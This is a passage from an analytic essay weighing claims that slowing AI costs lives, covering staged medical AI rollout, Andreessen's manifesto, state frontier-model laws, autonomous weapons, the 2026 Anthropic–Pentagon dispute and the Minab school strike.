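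This is staged deployment. Arithmetic like that in RAND's study of test driving shows how much each stage can establish. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. But if the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 patients, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. So catching a system that is occasionally dangerous depends on the continuing checks, because the early stages can only catch one that is plainly bad.

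Whether 100 is the right number depends on how much harm the AI could do. For acne creams, an error rate somewhat below 1% may be acceptable, because the worst outcomes are rarely serious and a patient can stop using the cream. Medicines for heart disease or diabetes would need more patients in the supervised stages, and probably a required blood test for some drugs.

Penn LDI criticised Utah's approach to autonomous prescribing after the first pilot, arguing that governments should measure the risks "before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs". It wants a national authority to set standards, since passing a medical exam no longer shows that a model is ready for practice. Nolla's first stage partly meets Penn LDI's objection, because a physician sees each prescription before the patient gets it. A national standard would also save companies from repeating the process in fifty states,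 which Pandolfi wanted to avoid.

The acne pilot can't save many lives, because acne is rarely fatal. The renewal pilot could, and Utah could test this by offering automatic renewals to a random half of eligible patients and comparing how many in each group end up in hospital. The trial would cost little, because the software and records already exist, and it would include people who would not otherwise have seen a doctor, whom most medical trials leave out.

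## General AI laws: the claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder"

Researchers can test a hospital warning system and count how many lives it saves, but general AI laws are harder to connect to deaths. These laws cover many kinds of AI, or the most powerful models regardless of use, and some contain no rules about medicine. Someone who argues that such a law causes deaths has to show that it delays a particular product that would have prevented them.

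### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known version of the argument comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he wrote that AI "can save lives — if we let it", because medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He added that AI can fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that if someone prevents an AI from existing, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder".

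The manifesto contains no estimate of how many people AI would save or how many deaths a given rule would cause. Its three examples also differ in strength. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and Waymo's record is good evidence that software can prevent many of these crashes. Friendly fire kills far fewer people. AI may shorten pandemics by speeding up vaccine design, but it may also help somebody make a dangerous virus, so slowing some kinds of AI could save lives. The claim that "any deceleration" costs lives is therefore too strong. Andreessen could more easily have defended the claim that slowing all AI costs lives on balance.

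The manifesto mattered partly because Marc Andreessen wrote it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and would soon host him at a forum on AI. Several technology executives praised the manifesto. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with most of its statements but objected to accelerating AI when it might threaten human survival.

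According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, the passage on saving lives would have been a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there, but he added a list of "enemies" that included risk management, tech ethics, and trust and safety. His own firm has a code of ethics, and Meta, whose board he sat on, employs many people to work on trust and safety.

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology itself, and noted that venture capitalists like him gain if markets alone decide how people use AI. His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want numbers that support it. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked whether anyone was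 seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and asked about the lives AI might end.

### Counting the cost of a pause

Seven months earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had called for something close to that. Its open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

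R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, was one of the replies. The three had served on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, where Cleveland Clinic researchers told them about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about possible treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. They wrote that a pause "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances".

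Orrell, Thierer and Meserole described the letter as a call to freeze AI research and deployment, but it asked for much less. Programs that look for strokes in brain scans are small and specialised, so the letter would not have affected them. The argument is stronger for Alzheimer's drugs, since a better general model might help researchers find one. They acknowledged that many breakthroughs would take years to reach people anyway. A pause could still delay those breakthroughs, but only where the lack of a better model was what held them up.

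The journalist Kelsey Piper took the deaths more seriously than most opponents of a pause did, but still wanted AI to slow down. Piper was answering a complaint on Twitter that terminally ill people could not wait for a moratorium. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. If AI could do research as well as the best scientists, the world might go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. A cure for cancer that we might otherwise expect in 2200 could then arrive within years.

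If medicine could eventually prevent nearly all of the world's 150,000 daily deaths, reaching that point six months later would mean up to 27 million more deaths. That is far more than anyone has estimated for delays to drug approval or driverless cars, which is why people who expect very powerful AI find the argument so compelling. Piper had personal reasons to find it compelling too, because her grandparents were in their nineties and faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. But she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high, and that more time would help people learn to build such systems safely.

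Readers objected to the optimistic half of the essay on practical grounds, arguing that medicine is often short of things other than researchers. Scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the wait was for trials and manufacturing. One reader reasonably answered that even if trials take years, AI might still bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040. By the same reasoning, delaying the AI would delay the cure, unless the companies catch up after the pause. They might partly catch up, because chips and research would keep improving in the meantime.

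Another reader suggested slowing only the models that were becoming dangerous and leaving medical AI alone. This would avoid most of the harm from slowing AI, but the two groups overlap, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing viruses. People have continued to want to separate them. In the 2026 dispute over slowing frontier models, for example, Thayer (2026) argues in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* for shifting AI from improving itself to curing cancer.

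### Lives and cures in the fight over state laws

The first big legislative test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty biological attacks.

Opponents of SB 1047 mostly relied on arguments other than saving lives. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight organisations signed, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and warned of damage to investment, competition and California's technology industry. It does not mention cures or lives that AI might save. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave the state.

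*CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), by the trade association Chamber of Progress, predicts that generative AI will lead to medical advances against conditions like Alzheimer's, conversations with historical figures and easier film-making, and concludes that "this bill threatens those advances". It does not explain how the bill would delay an Alzheimer's drug. The association was objecting to an early draft, which required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. This requirement could have caused real delay, but amendments later replaced it with a duty of reasonable care.

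Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) begins with the state's lead in AI. His main objection was that the bill targeted models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of federal action mainly wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules. A few also argued that lives were at stake, including Pandolfi, who worried about makers of medical devices.

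The industry has spent heavily on the same goal. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, with close ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Newsio (2025) reported a $10 million campaign to get Congress to override state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) quotes the group's leaders promising to highlight what AI offers "workers and communities". In May 2026 the group was still looking for allies in the next Congress, and Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) says its pitch to voters was AI's economic benefits. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some ads funded by AI money did not mention AI.

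Cures appear more often in publicity that is not about a particular bill. TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, funds a campaign called AI for America. Among its examples, TechNet (2025) describes how AI finds hidden links between diseases that could lead to "life-saving breakthroughs", and TechNet (2024) promotes an MIT system for detecting pancreatic cancer early. The federal government has also used the promise of cures to justify spending. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prioritizes Harnessing American AI Innovation to Unlock Cures* (2025) announces more money and better data for research into childhood cancer, neither of which requires weakening a safety measure.

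### Frazier's cancer start-up

Frazier's *When Good Intentions Kill Cures* gives the clearest account of how a general AI law might kill people, using a hypothetical start-up in St. Louis in 2028. The start-up has trained a model that spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. A 2025 state law requires outside experts to audit every "automated decision system" for bias each year, but there are too few of those experts. The start-up runs out of money, its founders move to Singapore, and thousands of Americans miss a technology that would have saved them.

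Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, openly acknowledges making this up, but it fairly describes a believable mechanism. A rule that demands something nobody can supply can hold back a good product indefinitely, as the EU's missing technical standards might have done.

The number of deaths is plausible too, if everything goes well. Pancreatic cancer kills about 50,000 Americans a year, mostly because doctors find it too late to operate. If the model led to a cure for one in ten of them, each year of delay would mean 5,000 more deaths. But finding a cancer six months earlier is a surrogate measure for living longer. If the treatment doesn't work any better at that stage, the patient dies on the same day, having known about the cancer for six more months. In studies that measure survival from diagnosis, those extra months can look like a benefit, a problem known as lead-time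 bias.

Doctors would also have to use the model on people before they had symptoms. Only about 14 Americans in 100,000 develop pancreatic cancer each year. If doctors scanned 100,000 people and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy ones, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and detect at most 14 cancers. Doctors would probably use it on high-risk patients or on scans taken for other reasons, so it would save fewer people than the total number of deaths suggests.

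The audit might not be the main source of delay either. The start-up would need the FDA's permission to sell the model as a medical device, and getting it would probably require a clinical study. The audit would add no delay if auditors could do it during that time, but in Frazier's story there are too few auditors for that.

The audit might also save lives. If the start-up had trained its model mostly on scans of white patients, the model could miss more cancers in Black Americans, who get pancreatic cancer more often. A good audit would catch this. Frazier proposes rules for specific uses, expiry dates for laws, regular reviews of whether a law works, and enough money for the agencies that enforce it. These remedies would still allow such an audit, and they are sensible ways to reduce delay while keeping the protection.

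### Which laws would cover the start-up

The story is a good argument against a law only if that law would apply to the start-up. The table compares the three best-known state proposals on frontier models with the statute Frazier imagined.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Would it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that need more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, or that spend over $10 million fine-tuning such a model | Safety plan and ability to shut the model down; tests before release; no release at unreasonable risk of disaster; yearly outside audit | No |
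| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models that need more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (as the legislature passed it in June 2025) | Developers that spend at least $100 million on training | Publish a safety plan; take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage | No |
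| Frazier's imagined statute | Anyone with an "automated decision system" | Yearly bias audit by outside experts | Yes |

The details of SB 1047 come from the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A start-up could take a frontier model that cost $500 million, spend $2 million fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) to read scans, and have no duties as a developer under the bill. A summary by the bill's supporters, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, states that most AI start-ups, and everyone who builds applications, would have had little or nothing new to do.

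A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, lawmakers added a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, to spare smaller companies. That version required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

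Laws of the kind Frazier worries about do exist. The law firm Foley contrasts SB 1047 with Colorado's 2024 law, which regulates AI by industry or use. Such a law is aimed at products like cancer detectors, but the Colorado law's exemption for federally regulated products might have covered an FDA-cleared model.

Frazier also opposed RAISE, partly because there might be too few independent auditors. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, replied that objections like this would apply to almost any law, since every law has some vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. The reply is convincing for the auditor shortage, because a few teams of experts could audit the handful of companies that spend $100 million on training a model. They could not audit every business in the state that uses software to make decisions.

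Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, also argued against the ten-year ban on state laws. He reasoned that no American law dealt specifically with AI catastrophes in June 2025, so the first one could not create a patchwork, and other states could copy it. The amendments to RAISE suggest that he was right about the copying. Congress would have a better reason to step in if there were more broad laws like Frazier's.

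### How a frontier law could still delay medicine

A law can delay a company's products even if the law doesn't apply to the company. If a start-up builds its products on a frontier model, anything that delays the model may also delay those products.

SB 1047 would not have required the government's approval for a new model. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) cited in the bill's favour that companies would not need a licence or an agency's permission before training. The audits were yearly, so a developer would not have had to wait for one before each release. The tests could take time, but many leading developers were already doing similar ones, so the bill would have caused delay only where it required more. It would, however, have forbidden a release that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. A developer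 whose model failed its own tests might have had to hold it back for months, which could have delayed some medical research.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, raised a stronger objection. He told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks instead of concrete harms from applications. According to KQED, critics like Ng thought the threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing their models with smaller ones. Hospitals and medical start-ups often like downloadable models because they can run them on their own computers and keep patients' records private. If large companies had stopped releasing such models, the start-up in St. Louis might have had to use a worse model or pay for access.

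Wiener changed the bill in response. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". These changes removed the fear that a developer would have to shut down copies on other people's computers. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model would not cause a disaster, which is hard once anyone can download and change the model. Ng was right that this might discourage some releases, but nobody knows how many, or how many of those would have led to a medical product.

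The length of the delay matters a lot. For a rough calculation, suppose frontier models lead to medical products that save 100,000 lives a year. A law that delays all these products by two weeks would result in about 3,800 deaths. To make up for this, it would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by about 0.04 percentage points. A two-year delay would result in 200,000 deaths, and the law would have to reduce the chance by two percentage points.

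No one can measure a change of 0.04 percentage points in the risk of something that has never happened. But someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance of such a disaster only has to believe that the law prevents one in 25 of them to think it worth the delay. Two weeks probably overestimates the delay from a law that mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans, so the argument from saving lives is weak against it. The argument is much stronger against a rule that stops all development for years.

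Opponents of SB 1047 who called the risk theoretical would reject the comparison. They were right that no one had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, but the start-up in Frazier's argument is as speculative as the harms he calls "speculative". The benefits have better evidence, because some medical AI has already saved lives in trials, but that evidence mostly comes from specialised software that the frontier laws don't cover.

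### Whether it is murder

In law, murder is an unlawful killing, usually with intent to kill or seriously injure. A legislator who votes for a safety rule has no such intent and may well be trying to prevent deaths. Andreessen wrote "a form of murder", so he presumably meant that slowing AI is morally similar to murder. That is an ethical claim, and it does not follow from the number of lives AI would save, however large.

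Most people think killing is worse than failing to save. Someone who spends money on a holiday instead of giving it to a malaria charity may let a stranger die, but we don't treat that person like a poisoner. On this view, a government that slows AI has at worst failed to save people from their illnesses.

In an online argument about pausing AI, one opponent of a pause objected that a government that forbids work on medicine uses force to stop others from helping, while a company that chooses not to do the work only declines to help. If someone stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, we would blame the gunman for the patient's death. This is the best defence of Andreessen's comparison, because stopping a rescue does seem much worse than not attempting one.

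The other person in the argument replied that force does not make the difference. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation harms the patient without anyone using force, and the patient can sue. Forcing a scientist to retire early wrongs the scientist, but we would not usually say that it kills the people whom the scientist's discoveries might have saved. The explanation offered was that the disease kills these people, and that patients have a right to the surgeon's care, but nobody has a right to research that scientists have not yet done, unless the public has already paid for it. The opponent of a pause answered that a government should still try to prevent the deaths, whether or not anyone can sue.

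Both are partly right, depending on how close the patient is to the treatment. A rule that stops a willing company from selling a finished drug to a dying patient who wants it is quite like the gunman. If a patient in 2035 lacks a drug that researchers might have discovered with a model that a developer might have released sooner, the case is closer to the retired scientist. General AI laws mostly cause the second kind of loss, so "murder" fits them less well than it fits the drug rules that critics first attacked.

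The gunman also has no good reason for stopping the surgeon. Suppose instead that a police officer stops an ambulance from driving through a crowd, and the patient inside dies. The officer used force to block a rescue, but nobody would call it murder, because the officer was protecting the people in the street. If the crowd was small and could easily have moved, the officer made a terrible mistake. Whether a safety law is a mistake also depends on how much danger it prevents and how many people die because of it.

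Some philosophers doubt that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. In 1975 James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with another who plans to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. The second man seems just as wicked. But both men want the child dead, which is not true of people who support AI safety laws. The example also does not show that the difference never matters.

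A more practical reason to focus on consequences is that deaths from delay are as real as deaths from a dangerous product. A government choosing a policy should therefore count both, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser do for drugs.

This is a good reason to take the harm from delay seriously, but it does not justify calling delay "murder". If only the number of deaths matters, then releasing a dangerous system without testing it is a form of murder too. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* points out that Andreessen does not use the word for deaths caused by a lack of oversight. An investor who funds a cryptocurrency company when the same money would have saved lives in medicine would also be guilty. Andreessen could avoid that conclusion by saying that declining to help is different from stopping others from helping, but then he could no longer argue that only the consequences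 matter.

A law that leads to deaths isn't necessarily murder, or even a bad law. In the worked example, the six-month review led to an expected 125 deaths, but skipping it would have led to 500. The critic of the surgeon analogy accepted that heavy regulation might have "a cost of human lives", but noted that even this wording treats faster development as the default. Someone who starts from a slower pace could equally describe the deaths from a rushed release as the cost of speed.

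## Military AI: soldiers' lives as a reason to remove limits

A patient who takes a new drug bears most of its risk and gets most of its benefit. In war, a weapon protects soldiers on one side, while the people it might kill by mistake are mostly on the other, and the government that decides whether to use it answers only to its own side.

Some supporters of military AI argue that it protects a country's own soldiers, for instance by spotting an ambush, replacing a crew with a drone, or preventing friendly fire, which Andreessen's manifesto lists among the causes of death that AI can fix. Others argue that more precise weapons spare civilians. One system may do both, but the two aims can conflict. For example, waiting to see whether a figure in a doorway is armed can save a civilian's life, but it puts the soldier at greater risk.

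### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, in papers and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His argument starts from how people behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging property.

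Soldiers also shoot early because waiting may get them killed. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. It doesn't panic or want revenge for a dead friend. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and record what the soldiers around it do. Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, but he argues that if they obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilians and there would be a moral case for it.

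Arkin argued that robots should not be deployed until they obey the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until then. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and mainly in wars between states, where fighters are easier to tell from civilians than in an insurgency. So his argument supports developing autonomous weapons, but also a demanding safety measure.

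The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replied that robots could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, because the difference often depends on what a person intends. Current AI interprets scenes far better than the systems Sharkey was writing about, but enemies try to deceive it. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven, an American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are too old to describe the system now, but they show why a weapon needs testing in the conditions where soldiers would use it.

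Philosophers have raised objections to autonomous weapons that would still apply if the weapons were more accurate. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a machine should never decide to kill, however rarely it errs. But a civilian in a war zone might well prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill them, regardless of who would be to blame.

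A more practical reply is that Arkin compares a robot with an unaided soldier, but software could also warn a soldier or commander that a building is a school and leave the decision to them. If such warnings prevent most of the mistakes, the civilians they save are not a reason to remove people from the decision.

### The dispute over Claude

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved both reliability and human control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept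 its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

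Officials then cited the risk to soldiers. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that Anthropic was "potentially putting our warfighters at risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump posted that the company's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk, our Troops in danger". Hegseth accused it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives".

Anthropic also argued from saving lives. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, were vital, and that fully autonomous ones might become so. But he said frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. Anthropic also objected to mass surveillance,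 but on grounds of liberty rather than saving lives.

On 27 February Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the defence department to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. By then the Treasury, the health department and others had also cut off access.

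Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results because the department had issued designations under two laws. On 27 August a California court set aside the designation made under a law on sabotage by an adversary, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 25 September ruling, in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law behind that designation applies whatever the supplier's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

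On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, the designation stands and the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

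### Whether the limits endangered soldiers

Neither Trump nor Hegseth named an operation that the limits had hindered or estimated how many soldiers might die because of the limits. It is hard to see how the limit on surveillance could endanger soldiers, since it concerned Americans in the United States.

The limit on autonomous weapons could more plausibly endanger soldiers. Enemies can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that has to wait for a person's approval may be useless when soldiers most need it. An attack may also come too fast for anyone to approve each shot. For this reason, navies have long had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, though these guns don't need a language model.

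However, the limit could have led to soldiers' deaths only if the department had a weapon that worked with Claude and no equally good substitute for Claude. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The limits were also purely contractual. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its model, and Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the limits had not held back the military's use of Claude. The limits had therefore probably put very few soldiers at risk by February, and possibly none.

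The department's argument about the future was stronger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them during an operation if it needed an exception. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which according to Bot Mutiny was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Soldiers could die if that happened while a commander depended on it.

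The California court found no evidence that this could happen. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it, and Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to the operation. The appeals court answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions forever. Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

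This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, and the California court accepted that it was free to do so. It doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. If Claude was helping soldiers, removing it also carries a risk. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. The six-month transition reduced the danger, but anyone who counts the deaths that Anthropic's limits might cause should also count those that the switch might cause. Amodei offered to keep supplying the department at nominal cost until it had a replacement.

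### Maven and the school in Minab

The war soon tested AI targeting on a large scale. The American military relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence in one program. Maven suggests targets, helps staff rank ways of hitting them and works out the fuel and munitions needed, cutting planning time from hours or days to minutes. Language models such as Claude search and summarise documents for it.

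On 28 February, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to Egypt Independent.

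The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer show that it had separate entrances by early 2016. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but The Decoder reports that the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not share it.

Accounts of the cause put the blame in different places:

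- Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. The base had probably been on a target list for years, and reviewers missed public information about the school. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed it.
- Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were in the military's own targeting software.
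- Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported that old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts can all be true. People may have left an old entry in a database, Maven may have recommended the site because of that entry, and officers may have trusted the recommendation when they should have checked it. Palantir's software could then have worked as intended and still have contributed to the children's deaths. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline goes too far, because the review reportedly treated reliance on AI as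 one factor among several.

Nobody outside the government knows what any particular model did. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief shows the military also used Grok, Elon Musk's model, within Maven. In June Amodei did not know whether Claude had any part in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

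It is also unclear whether the children would have lived if the military had worked more slowly. An old target list could have led to the same strike without any AI. But a slower campaign might have given someone time to recheck the target, particularly if the staff responsible for protecting civilians had still been there. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that cuts had reduced that team at Central Command from ten people to one.

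### Whose deaths count

Suppose faster targeting saved American soldiers by destroying missile launchers before they could fire, but also killed Iranian civilians who would otherwise have lived. Whether it was justified would then depend on how much weight each group's lives are given.

The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they require commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets. They set no fixed ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are not under its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as around their own. Soldiers accept some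 risk as part of their role and civilians don't, which is a good reason not to shift all of that risk to civilians. But few people would ask a soldier to accept a very large risk to spare a civilian a tiny one.

Hegseth avoids this question by counting only "American lives". That might be reasonable for armour, which protects a soldier without endangering anyone else, but not for a weapon that selects whom to kill.

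Even the benefit to one's own soldiers may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries that drop safeguards to get ahead gain little because rivals catch up quickly. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If the enemy soon has equally fast targeting, soldiers on both sides may be in more danger than before.

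### What would show that faster targeting saves lives

Greater precision does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, because AI also makes it possible to strike more often. If staff working by hand select 100 targets and 2% are mistakes, they hit two wrong sites. If software halves the error rate but lets them strike 1,000 targets, they hit ten. Faster targeting then saves lives overall only if

*S* > *h* × (*e*₁*N*₁ − *e*₀*N*₀)

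where *S* is the number of lives that the faster campaign saves in other ways, *h* the average number of people who die in a mistaken strike, *e* the share of strikes that are mistakes and *N* the number of strikes, with 1 for the faster campaign and 0 for the slower one. If a mistaken strike kills 20 people on average, the faster campaign in this example has to save more than 160 lives to make up for its eight extra mistakes. (This leaves out civilians who die near a target that was correct.)

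It might well save that many. Hitting a launcher in time can save everyone its missile would have killed, and a campaign that ends a war months sooner could save thousands. But estimating *S* is very hard because it requires knowing how the war would have gone with slower targeting. The number of targets struck can't serve as a proxy for *S*, since striking more targets could also prolong or widen a war.

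The error rate is much easier to study, and the military could measure it outside combat. It could give Maven and a team of analysts the same old target files, some containing evidence that a site has become a school or clinic, and count how many of those sites each one catches. The Minab file would be an obvious one to include. In a real campaign, investigators could examine a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and compare the error rates for sites that AI suggested and sites that people found.

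Outsiders rarely get such evidence. Target lists and intelligence are secret for good reasons, foreign investigators often can't reach the site, and the military that carried out a strike usually decides what to publish about it. Driverless-car companies have to report crashes to an independent regulator, but no comparable body receives a report of every airstrike. Investigators gave Central Command their findings on Minab in April, according to Egypt Independent, and Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

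Secrecy also makes claims of success hard to check. Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir was promoting its targeting software with a focus on protecting civilians. The software may be able to do this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Checking an old target against new images is a promising way to save civilians, and it doesn't require faster strikes or taking people out of the decision.

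The Pentagon could keep its target lists secret and still publish how many strikes it carried out, how many it later judged to be mistakes, and how many in each group were suggested by AI.

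## Bostrom's calculation: how much risk superintelligence would be worth

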